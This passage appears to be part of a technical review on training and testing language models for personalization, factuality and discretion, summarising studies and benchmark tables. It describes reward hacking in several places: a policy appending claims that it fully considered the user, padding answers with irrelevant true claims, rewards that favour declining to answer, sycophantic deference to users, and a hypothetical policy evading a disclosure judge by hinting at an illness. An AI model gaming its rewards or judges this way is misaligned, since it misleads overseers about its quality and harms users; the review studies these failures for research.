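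The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model has only a small gap, scoring 97.6% on easy comparisons and 93.5% on hard ones. These scores call for some caution because Land and Bikel found that this model family showed unusual agreement with wrong labels. They also found many doubtful labels in RM-Bench where a very short "right" answer is compared with a detailed "wrong" one.

The same design would work for a sensitivity score. A developer could write the party message in the user's style and in a neutral style, each with and without the diagnosis. The sensitivity penalty should depend on whether the message includes the diagnosis, not on its style. The personalization score may reasonably depend on both, because most users would like a message less if it revealed their diagnosis to colleagues.

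## Training experiments that change the rewards

The tests so far run a scorer on existing answers. In training, the policy generates new answers and each update makes high-scoring text more common, so a scoring flaw that affects one test answer in a hundred can spread to most of the policy's output. Researchers look for such effects by training copies of a model on different rewards and comparing their outputs. Among early experiments, a 2023 Google study came closest to using all three scores. It rewarded personalization and factuality but had no score for sensitive content.

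### Film recommendations with four rewards

In *Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Jeong, Chow and colleagues (2023) trained a model called P4LM to write film pitches. P4LM receives a description of the film and two lists of numbers, one for the film and one for the user. A recommender system learned these lists from MovieLens 25M, a collection of ratings by 162,541 users. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products predicts how the user would rate the film. P4LM is a small version of Google's PaLM 2. A much larger version wrote the film descriptions, a profile of each user's tastes, and example pitches for a first round of supervised training.

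Reinforcement learning then used a KL penalty and a weighted sum of four rewards:

| Reward | How the team built it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | An entailment classifier's probability that the film description supports the pitch | 2.0 |
| Appeal | A scorer trained on a language model's choices of the more convincing of two pitches | 0.1 |
| Personalization | A scorer trained to rank a pitch tailored to the user above the original text | 1.0 |
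| Preference relevance | Similarity in meaning between the pitch and those of the user's tastes that bear on the film | 1.0 |

Precision is the factuality reward here. The team found the weights by grid search, which means trying many combinations and keeping the best.

Factuality's weight of 2.0 doesn't necessarily make it the main goal, because the scores have different scales. Precision runs from 0 to 1, while average personalization scores differed by more than 11 points between models. If training used the same scales as the published results, moving from the supervised model to P4LM added only 0.34 to the total reward through precision (2.0 × 0.17) but 6.34 through personalization.

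The team used 200 pairs of users and films to compare P4LM with four models, each trained on a single reward. Human raters also scored the single-reward models from 1 to 5.

| Rewards in training | Precision | Personalization | Appeal | Relevance | Raters: precision | Raters: personalization | Raters: appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 0.54 | −12.28 | −0.83 | 93.14 | – | – | – |
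| All four (P4LM) | 0.71 | −5.94 | 3.45 | 90.94 | – | – | – |
| Precision | 0.76 | −11.23 | −0.64 | 92.02 | 4.18 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
| Personalization | 0.47 | −0.77 | 8.62 | 90.20 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.05 |
| Appeal | 0.52 | −6.40 | 6.05 | 90.21 | 4.53 | 3.94 | 4.43 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | −10.61 | 0.72 | 92.46 | 4.44 | 3.93 | 4.39 |

P4LM is a reasonable compromise between precision and personalization, judging by the automatic scores. Its gains over the supervised model were 77% of the precision-only model's gain in precision and 55% of the personalization-only model's gain in personalization. Training on precision alone did little for personalization. Training on personalization alone made the pitches better tailored but less faithful to the film descriptions, lowering precision from 0.54 to 0.47.

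The personalization-only model also got a higher appeal score than the appeal-only model. Jeong and colleagues suggest that well-tailored text may be inherently appealing. A simpler explanation is that the personalization scorer learned partly from examples of persuasion, since the prompt used to produce tailored pitches for the training data asked for text that would be more convincing to the user.

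Training on the preference relevance reward alone did not raise the relevance score, and it lowered P4LM's by about two points. In runs with different mixtures of rewards, more weight on precision raised the relevance score, but more weight on relevance lowered precision.

### What the human ratings show

The 100 raters saw a plot, a user profile and a pitch, and marked how far they agreed with three statements, which covered precision, appeal and personalization. The precision statement was that all the information in the pitch was grounded in the plot. The precision-only model had the highest automatic precision score but the lowest precision rating. Similarly, the personalization-only model had the highest automatic appeal score but the lowest appeal rating. Personalization ratings differed by at most 0.04, although the automatic personalization scores differed by more than ten points.

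Jeong and colleagues see the precision result as a sign of reward hacking. They argue for several rewards so that each one keeps the policy from exploiting the others.

The disagreement between raters and scorers is probably real. The published margins on the ratings are 0.05 to 0.07. If these are standard errors, chance would rarely produce the 0.35 gap between the highest and lowest precision ratings. But the gap is small on a five-point scale, and all four models averaged above 4.

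It could also have a cause other than hacking. An entailment reward favours retelling the plot, as P4LM did at length in a pitch for *Frozen*. A long retelling gives raters many statements to check, and one mistake makes "all the information" false. The appeal-only model may have received the highest precision rating because a pitch that is mostly praise contains little to dispute. The raters judged personalization on behalf of someone else, using a written profile, so they may have missed differences that the actual user would notice.

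These ratings don't test the argument for using several rewards. The raters did not judge P4LM or the supervised model, so the results can't show whether combining the rewards helped or whether any single reward made the pitches worse than before.

The experiments also don't show whether pitches disclose guesses about users. The user profiles contain such guesses, including one that a user is probably dark and cynical, and no part of the reward would penalize a pitch for hinting at it.

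### Removing one reward at a time

In the same year, Wu and colleagues did the opposite with their question-answering model, starting from three rewards (relevance, factuality and completeness) and removing one at a time. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer because the model copied from its source documents, and the share of relevant text fell from 51.6% to 24.9%. Without the factuality reward, answers became 23% shorter and more relevant, but only 64.0% of sentences passed the factuality scorer, compared with 73.5% before reinforcement learning. Without the completeness reward, answers were concise and mostly factual but left out relevant information.

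Leaving a quality out of the reward can therefore make that quality worse than it would be without reinforcement learning. This also happened to precision in the film model trained only on the personalization reward.

The balance also shifted during training. Relevance rose for about 250 steps and then declined, completeness fell and then rose, and factuality rose throughout, so the trade-off depends partly on when training stops. The scorers that supplied the rewards also produced these results, and the factuality scorer agreed with human labels on only 77.8% of sentences. Human annotators preferred the model trained on all three rewards in 30.5% of cases and a model trained on a single preference score in 24.5%, with ties in the rest.

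### Stopping before a score becomes misleading

These experiments push each score as high as the weights and the KL penalty allow, which can be past the point where the score still tracks human ratings. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for that point in each component of a combined reward and used it as the training target.

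A developer can find the target by training a policy on the reward without a KL penalty and plotting an independent measure of quality against the score. The target is the score at which quality peaks. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, repeats this search several times and keeps the most cautious result.

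Training then keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to reach its target, using Lagrange multipliers as the weights. Suppose a factuality score stops tracking human judgement above 0.80. An ordinary weighted sum would still reward the policy for moving from 0.80 to 0.90, but this method would not. Moskovitz and colleagues report that it kept each reward within its useful range and improved the evaluation results. They also describe a version that searches for the targets during a single training run.

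The method needs a trustworthy independent measure of quality. For personalization, the best measure would be users' own judgement, which is expensive to collect repeatedly during training. The original experiments also used rule-based rewards, so they are weaker evidence about learned scores for taste or privacy.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, 2024) reports on another protection, training on several reward models at once and combining their scores cautiously. With PPO, this always reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

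However, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) points out that the members of such an ensemble can share errors. For example, two factuality scorers that read the same search results will both miss any evidence missing from those results. The paper also notes that a KL penalty can fail when a scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. Its method, PAR, caps the reward at 1 by using the Bradley–Terry probability that the answer beats a reference answer.

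Li and colleagues say that limits on average scores are now widely studied, but the limits in their formulation are minimums. A minimum keeps the factuality score from falling too low but doesn't stop the policy from raising it into a range where it is unreliable. In their April 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues recommend limiting the optimization itself, for example by watching for warning signs and stopping early.

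### Written critiques in place of a single personalization score

Training a model on a single personalization score can quickly go wrong. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 to answer questions using a written user profile. They first used PPO with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. Results kept improving with more data, whereas supervised training and direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate scorer) soon levelled off.

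But the answers became long and only superficially tailored. The policy learned to add a closing note about how well the answer suited the user, which raised the reward far more than it improved the answer. In one of the team's examples of such problems, the answer recommends restaurants near a robotics exhibition. It addresses the user by name, mentions her Tesla Model Y, and compares a restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of a servo motor. It ends with an assurance that it has fully considered her background and preferences.

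Zhu and colleagues replaced the single score with a generative reward model that writes a critique and then gives three grades from −5 to +5. The final score is

0.35 × helpfulness + 0.40 × personalization + 0.25 × naturalness

The personalization grade measures appropriate use of the profile, so reciting irrelevant details should lower it. Forced comparisons should lower the naturalness grade. An answer with grades of 4 for helpfulness, 3 for personalization and −2 for naturalness has a total of 2.1. If removing the mention of the servo motor raised naturalness to 3, the total would rise to 3.35.

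The policy also uses each critique to rewrite its answer. The reward model grades the new version, and training uses a mixture of original and rewritten answers. The team calls this Critique-Post-Edit.

They tested the versions on 300 questions by having a language model compare each answer with one from GPT-4o, and adjusted the win rates for length. With the 7-billion-parameter policy and six answers per question in every setting, the results were:

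| Reward in training | Win rate against GPT-4o | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 51.8% | 995 |
| Critique and three grades | 59.5% | 409 |
| Critique and three grades, with rewriting | 64.1% | 447 |

In the main comparison, the full method raised the win rate from 53.1% to 64.1% for this policy and from 65.2% to 76.8% for a 14-billion-parameter one. (The paper's table has 61.6% in place of 65.2%, but the results for the separate groups of questions average to 65.2%, the figure in the text.)

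The new scorer was only slightly better at ranking existing answers. On a benchmark of personalized answers, the 14-billion-parameter version picked the better answer in 80.6% of pairs, compared with 78.7% for a single-score model of the same size. This difference of about two points went with a difference of almost eight points in win rate after training, and with answers less than half as long. This is good evidence that ranking tests alone aren't enough to predict how a scorer will behave in training.

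It is less clear which change produced the benefit. The new scorer writes a critique before grading, gives separate grades, and learned from a second round of labels by GPT-4o-mini. The team did not test a scorer that writes a critique but gives only one grade, so the benefit may come more from the critique than from the separate grades.

The results also depended on how the team chose rewritten answers for training. When they used half of the answers, random selection gave 64.1%, selecting the highest-scoring ones gave 57.0%, and selecting by improvement over the original gave 53.7%. Zhu and colleagues think that training needs poor examples as well as good ones. Another possible reason is that selecting by score gives the scorer's mistakes more influence.

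The final judge was also a language model, GPT-4.1. Its agreement with three human experts was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.70. This supports the judge's reliability, but the experts were assessing answers for invented people rather than for themselves.

The method does not grade factuality or sensitivity separately. Accuracy is part of the helpfulness grade, so a high personalization grade can make up for a false statement. The habit of reciting a user's details would also be a more serious problem in text that other people will read.

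### Changing the parts of a factuality reward

Chen and colleagues tested whether a relevance score can stop similar padding in factual answers. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different parts of their three-part factuality reward, which covers precision, detail and relevance. These are the averages over six benchmarks:

| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
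|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail weight 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weight 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Combining the precision and detail rewards, without the relevance reward, gave the best results on precision and supported claims. But those answers ranked lowest in the judge's preferences, and the team found that they contained many correct but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance reward to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the preference figure by 10.9 points.

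This is better evidence than the film study that one reward can restrain another, because the combined models went through the same tests as the rest. Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge the final answers, rather than the much weaker Llama model that supplied the relevance reward in training. Still, the training reward and the precision figures both come from versions of VeriScore, so any errors the two versions share would inflate the gain.

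### Reproducing five factuality methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce this method, which they call FactGRPO, along with four others. None of the five reproduced in full. Because the original papers used different models, data and measures, the team also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and ran the same tests on each version. The long-answer tests were 495 requests for biographies and 253 other requests for factual information. The short-answer tests were 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

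| Method | What the reward favours | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | TruthfulQA: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 12.0 | 35.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | A high share of supported claims | 10.6 | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | Many supported claims and few unsupported ones | 11.7 | 34.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with some credit for declining | 11.3 | 28.1% | 40.3% |
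| FactGRPO | Precision, with a small bonus for relevance | 10.1 | 34.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | Agreement with short reference answers | 0.4 | 37.4% | 17.0% |

No method substantially improved on the original model in any test. FAITH's high precision on biographies is an artefact, because its training cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. The only other significant gain was FactGRPO's on biographies, scored after the team removed irrelevant claims. A measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims rose from 0.325 to 0.342, but the gain was no longer significant when the team slightly raised the number of claims it expected from a complete answer.

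The reward in KnowRL can favour declining to answer. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. This is less than the 1 point for declining whenever p is below two thirds, as it is on hard questions.

In a reproduction on 500 SimpleQA questions, the KnowRL team's released model improved accuracy from 2.00% to 5.71% by the published measure, which excludes questions the model declines. The share it declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

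FactGRPO's weakness is instead padding like that in the answer about Leon Wildes. When a model trained without the relevance part of the reward was asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, it described garden designers in general, and its answer scored 0.93 for factuality.

With the full reward, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant claims, but the other methods that gave long answers had at least as many. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by 1.4 for the original model and 1.1 for FactGRPO. On the other long-answer test, the reductions were 4.0 and 4.4. So padding does raise the reward, but there is little sign that this training run increased padding. Chen and colleagues' results without the relevance part of the reward are stronger evidence that training can increase it.

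As a result, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the other requests among the models that gave long answers. These figures are upper limits. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 claims by hand and, where they agreed with each other, confirmed only 55% of the filter's "irrelevant" labels.

FactGRPO and FAITH lost about 18 and 25 points on TruthfulQA, mostly during the supervised training on example answers that comes before training on rewards. After that stage alone, their scores had already fallen to 23.6% and 16.5%. For all the methods with a separate supervised stage, later training on rewards or preferences changed accuracy on the short-answer tests by no more than 0.7 points. Amatya and colleagues suggest that the supervised stage fixes the format and length of answers, leaving little for the reward to change.

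The weakest part of the reproduction is the limited training for FactGRPO. The team trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original amount, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper, and the reward barely changed. The reproduction therefore neither confirms nor refutes the original result.

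The comparison also uses only one 8-billion-parameter model and one training run per method, so it can't show how much results vary between runs. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of a web search also changed the results, lowering precision by about 20 points for the models that answered at length and moving FactGRPO from below the original model to significantly above it.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five original teams about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team replied before publication. It supplied missing training data and confirmed that one configuration file was lost.

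## Factual errors and sensitive disclosures in personalized answers

Many assistants personalize their answers without training on the individual user. They save facts about the user as short notes, called memories, and add them to the prompt in later conversations. Researchers can easily test the effects by asking the same question with and without the notes. Since 2025, several teams have graded such answers on how well they suit the user and also on accuracy or discretion. Almost none trained a model on the grades, so the results mostly describe how already trained models behave.

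### Wrong answers that come from a user's history

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, blame personalization for an error only if the model answers correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. For a question x and user information u:

error(x, u) = 1 if the most likely answer to x given u is wrong and the most likely answer to x alone is right; otherwise 0

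The PFQABench benchmark has 1,000 questions, two for each of 500 users with long chat histories. One of each user's questions depends on the chat history, and the other is a general-knowledge question with the same answer for everybody. A judge model marks the answers. The personal score is the percentage of history questions that the tested model gets right, and the factual score is the percentage of general-knowledge questions it gets right.

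Without any remedy, factual scores were very low, between 8.8% and 40.4% across three open models and four ways of adding the history. These scores may not be typical, because the team deliberately chose general questions that resembled the user's past conversations but that the history couldn't answer. Questions the model would have missed anyway also lower the score, and the main results include no run without the history. The prompts also told the model to answer "based on the relevant chat history" or a summary of it, even when the history was no help, so a model could fail by following its instructions.

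Better evidence comes from a test that varied how much of the history went into the prompt. In all three models, factual accuracy fell as the prompt included more of the history.

Sun and colleagues argue that the user's history causes these errors by shifting the model's internal activations partly along the direction that carries factual knowledge. For example, a shift of length 2 whose cosine with that direction is −0.3 moves the activations 0.6 backwards along it. A shift at right angles to it would leave the facts unaffected. As evidence, they compared final-layer activations with and without the history and found a larger difference when the history led to a wrong answer. But a wrong answer also contains different words, which would change the activations under almost any explanation of the errors.

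Their remedy, FPPS, works on these activations while the model is answering:

1. It uses the layer where the history most changes the probability of the correct answer.
2. A small classifier reads that layer and estimates the probability p that the history is distorting a fact. It learned from general questions that the history had spoiled and personal questions that the history had made answerable.
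3. If p is above a threshold, FPPS subtracts the whole shift, which restores the activations the model would have had without the history. Otherwise it makes a small adjustment in proportion to p − 0.5, towards factual answering if this is positive and towards the history if it is negative.

This is the mixed version. The hard version only does the subtraction, and the soft version only makes the small adjustments. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a written user profile in the prompt, the results were:

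| Version | Personal score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Hard | 37.6% | 80.8% |
| Soft | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Mixed | 46.4% | 75.2% |

Across all twelve combinations of model and personalization method, the mixed version lowered the personal score by at most 3.6 points, and in eleven of them it raised the factual score to at least 75%. Personalization and factuality therefore hardly conflict on this benchmark.

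However, the classifier may have learned to recognize the type of question instead of a distortion, because all its examples of harm were general questions and all its examples of benefit were personal ones. Many real questions are both general and personal. When the runner asks whether she can take a painkiller with her antidepressant, the model needs medical knowledge and her history, and removing the history would be dangerous.

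Sun and colleagues also simulated lessons in which larger language models taught small ones with 1 or 3 billion parameters. Each pupil asked follow-up questions and then retried a question it had got wrong. Pupils' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average with a personalized teacher than with an ordinary one, and FPPS recovered 7.0%. But the ordinary teacher was instructed to explain in detail, as if to a beginner, while the personalized one had to answer concisely from the chat history. Shorter explanations could account for part of the gap. The experiment also gives no estimate of how much human learners would lose.

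### Preferences that change a correct answer

A single stated preference can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen models on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, common sense and popular misconceptions. It then added a preference relevant to the question, such as a liking for concise explanations, and measured the breakage rate, which is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-4.1, 11.5% for GPT-4o mini and 26% for Mistral 7B, the worst of the fourteen.

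Breakage counts only losses. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without a preference and 80 with one, but only 76 questions are correct both times. Its breakage rate is 4/80 = 5%, although its accuracy hasn't changed. Performance variation also counts gains. It is one minus the ratio of questions answered correctly both times to questions answered correctly at least once, which here is 1 − 76/84 = 9.5%.

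GPT-4.1 had a variation above 8% and a breakage of 5.0%, so it must have gained at least three correct answers for every five it lost. For the strongest models, preferences therefore seem to reduce the stability of answers more than their accuracy.

Some of the breakage comes from missing option letters rather than factual errors. The marking depends on finding the letter of the chosen option in the response, so an answer could be right in substance and still count as broken. Okite and colleagues found that responses written to suit a preference were much less likely to include a letter.

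On the questions about misconceptions, requests for clarity caused the fewest errors, and requests for context or practical examples caused more. On some academic questions, preferences disrupted the model's reasoning. For most models, adding irrelevant preferences had little effect on how often personalization caused errors, but made them more likely to miss the relevant preference. Asking the model to reason step by step or criticize its own answer gave mixed results.

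Their remedy, Pref-Aligner, uses two models. The first answers without seeing the preference, and the second edits the answer to suit the user, changing as little as possible. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Pref-Aligner reduced breakage from 5.6% to 1.1% (the paper's text has 1.3%). The share of answers that were either wrong or ignored the preference fell less, from 9.0% to 6.5%, so most of the remaining failures are ignored preferences.

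The method works better for preferences about presentation than for personal facts that should determine an answer's content. If the runner asks for a training plan, the first model would write one for someone with healthy legs, and a light edit wouldn't fix it.

### The personalization tax

Personalization can also affect the reward models that score answers. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight preference-learning methods on three datasets. They call any loss of a model's core abilities when it adapts to individual users a "personalization tax". To measure it, they took a reward model that already did well on the first version of RewardBench, trained it further on personal preferences, and tested it again.

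Before this training, the scorer ranked 92% of the safety pairs and 84% of the reasoning pairs correctly. Afterwards, the results were:

| Dataset | One scorer for all users: safety | Reasoning | One scorer per user: safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 83% | 75% | 88% | 83% |
| TL;DR (human ratings of summaries) | 87% | 83% | 93% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS (simulated users with opposite tastes) | 70% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

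Dong and colleagues attribute declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning to personalization, but the table points to a different cause. The shared scorer, which isn't personalized, lost up to 22 points on safety, while the personal scorers lost at most 10. The shared scorer also did worse than the personal ones on both safety and reasoning on every dataset.

Users in P-SOUPS have opposite tastes by design, so their choices largely cancel out when pooled. The shared scorer predicted only 49% of those choices, about the same as guessing, and still lost more of its earlier ability than the personal scorers did. For PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues chose answers that differ little in harmfulness, so the data don't teach a scorer to recognize harm. The "tax" therefore probably comes from further training on narrow or contradictory preferences. Mixing safety comparisons into the training data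 might reduce it.

A shared scorer is also less accurate for people with unusual tastes. On PersonalLLM, it predicted 35% of the choices of the user who disagreed most with the majority, while that user's own scorer predicted 71%.

All of these are ranking tests, so they don't show how many more unsafe answers a policy would give after training on such a scorer.

### Private details in messages to other people

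An assistant with a memory can also disclose true facts to the wrong person. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measures this with ten fictional users, each with about 147 stored details on topics such as health, money, relationships and legal trouble. A model with access to all of a user's details writes messages for about 46 tasks per user, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. In an average task, about 7 details are necessary and 84 are inappropriate to share.

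GPT-5 labelled each combination of detail and task by judging it repeatedly from the viewpoints of people who care a lot, moderately or little about privacy. The team kept a label only when all the judgements agreed.

Completeness is the average share of the necessary details that a message includes. The violation rate is a stricter measure, the share of details that a model reveals at least once where it shouldn't, across all tasks and five attempts at each. If a detail has a 1% chance of appearing in any one message, it has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, chance of appearing in at least one of 40. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each task.

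| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Mireshghallah and colleagues see a trade-off, because GPT-4o had both the fewest violations and the lowest completeness. But only GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are on the Pareto front. Each of the other five models did worse on both measures than some other model, so a good deal of their leakage did not make their answers more complete. GPT-5's result may be inflated because GPT-5 also supplied the labels. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

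The models often chose the relevant area of life but included more details from it than the task required. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 81.7% of the necessary financial details but also 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Other disclosures were unrelated to the task. One message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus, and one to a landlord mentioned a suspended nursing licence.

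Prompts that stressed privacy lowered both violations and completeness. Reasoning before answering worked better, reducing violations in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with almost no effect on completeness.

*HEAMS* (2026), a comparison of memory systems from November, measures usefulness and discretion in the same answer. It covers 729 tasks:

| Memory system | Forbidden details leaked | Allowed details used | Helpful | Helpful with no leak |
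|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2% | 26.5% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Everything in the prompt | 50.8% | 96.5% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 50.2% | 84.6% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 45.5% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG | 53.3% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 35.3% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem, recalling only what the task needs | 16.7% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

Putting everything in the prompt makes nearly every answer helpful, but more than two thirds of those helpful answers disclose sensitive information. An assistant with no memory gives helpful answers without such disclosures more often than any memory system that lacks the recall rule.

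The ranking of the methods depends on how the scores are combined. When the share of forbidden details leaked is subtracted from the share of allowed details used, putting everything in the prompt scores 45.8 and MilaMem with the recall rule scores 40.8. When only answers that pass on both qualities are counted, MilaMem with the recall rule comes out far ahead.

Preferences, as well as facts, can be out of place in an answer. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model leaves out a stored preference when it doesn't suit a message to a third party. For example, the runner's taste for dry humour suits a message to her club, but probably not one to her insurance company.

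### Memories that distort answers to the user

A memory can make an answer worse even if only the user reads that answer. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 questions in three groups. In 200 of them, the memories include facts from an unrelated part of the user's life, which the answer should leave out. In another 200, the question is objective but the memories include a belief or trait of the user, and the model fails if it defers to the user. This fault, called sycophancy, also led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025. The last 100 questions require a memory and test whether the model uses it.

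The median failure rates were 53% for irrelevant memories, 97.8% for sycophancy and 16.5% for useful memories. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Irrelevant memory used | Sycophancy | Useful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |

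The first two rates are high partly because the team used a search algorithm to find questions that made models fail, and counted a model as failing a question if any one of three attempts went wrong. The rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often users encounter these errors. The models also predate the current generation.

Filtering memories before the model sees them can remove useful ones too. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that admitted only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. As they tightened it, the use of irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures on useful memories rose from 20% to 97%. A filter that used a language model to choose memories cut the use of irrelevant ones from 50% to 31% and raised failures on useful ones from 19% to 27%, but left sycophancy almost unchanged. That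 makes sense, because a belief about the subject of a question is relevant by most standards. The model has to see such a belief without treating it as evidence.

### Advice that is unsafe for one user

Advice can be riskier when it draws on less personal information, whereas in the cases so far, less information has usually meant less risk. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. For example, a hard interval session is ordinary advice for most runners but harmful for one with a stress fracture. A safety scorer can't distinguish these cases if its input omits the fracture.

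*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark that tests how much knowing about the user helps a model. Its 14,000 scenarios cover seven sensitive areas, including health, money and relationships. Some scenarios come from Reddit posts and others are synthetic. Each one pairs a question, such as whether to leave a partner of five years, with up to ten facts about the user, including age, job, emotional state and any history of self-harm. Six models answered with and without these facts.

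Facts about the user raised the average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, which averages ratings for sensitivity to risk, empathy, and fit with the user's circumstances. A model that knows nothing about the user can hardly do well on fit. This is good evidence that context improves advice, but the gain in safety alone could be smaller.

An assistant may not need all ten facts. Wu, Sun and colleagues built an agent, RAISE, that asks for the most informative ones first. An offline search finds which facts to request, and in what order, for many kinds of question. When a user asks something similar, the agent follows that order and checks after each reply whether it knows enough to answer safely. RAISE improved safety scores by up to 31.6% while asking users an average of 2.7 questions. A developer who wants to store as little user data as possible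 could therefore get much of the benefit from a few well-chosen facts.

Personal context can also weaken a model's safeguards. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) presents a benchmark in which harmless facts from past conversations make a harmful request look legitimate. So a safety score has to take the user into account without treating a dangerous request as acceptable because the user's history is harmless.

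### Real conflicts and avoidable ones

A developer who sees one score fall as another rises would often be wrong to assume that the qualities conflict and to look for better weights.

A false answer that agrees with a user's belief may earn a higher rating from that user, but it doesn't help the user or anyone else. The conflict is between the truth and the rating, which is a poor measure of what suits the user. In PersistBench, how well models used helpful memories was only weakly correlated with how often they flattered the user (r = −0.25), and with 18 models that correlation could easily be due to chance. A prompt that told models to judge each memory's relevance and never treat a user's beliefs as fact also gave a better balance than one that told them to ignore memories by default.

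The conflict is more serious for health details. Using the fact that a user has depression can make advice to that user safer, but mentioning it in a message to the user's landlord can do real harm. As with the runner's antidepressant, a scorer can treat the two texts differently if its input includes who will read each one.

The hardest tradeoffs between usefulness and privacy occur within a single message. A tenant asking a landlord for more time to pay the rent might win sympathy by mentioning an illness, but people will disagree about whether that is worth the loss of privacy. CIMemories leaves such cases out because it keeps only unanimous labels. Of the 147 details in an average profile, about 56 are neither clearly necessary nor clearly inappropriate for a typical task. How to weigh usefulness against privacy for these details depends on the user, whom an assistant could ask.

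### From benchmark scores to training rewards

Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that models overshare because developers train them to be helpful, and sharing everything is an easy way to seem helpful. They suggest adding a penalty for inappropriate disclosure to the reward. Their experiment can't test either idea because it compares finished models that differ in size, data and training, so it can't isolate the effect of any reward.

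*Privacy Collapse* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning. Harmless-looking training made models worse on CIMemories at telling which details a task needs and which are inappropriate to share. In one example, a model fine-tuned to be helpful brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. This is evidence that training can make models less discreet, but it doesn't show whether penalizing sensitive disclosures would prevent that.

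A measure that works well for testing models may fail as a training reward. The judge in CIMemories counts a detail as revealed only if the message explicitly states its full value. That is reasonable for grading models that have never trained against the judge. But a policy trained on it could learn to write "my heart medication went up again" in a message to a landlord, instead of giving the drug and the date. It would avoid the penalty, and the landlord would still learn about the illness. To check for this, a developer would have to train copies of one model with and without the penalty, then ask people what they could infer from the messages.

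## Comparing scores with what users prefer and write

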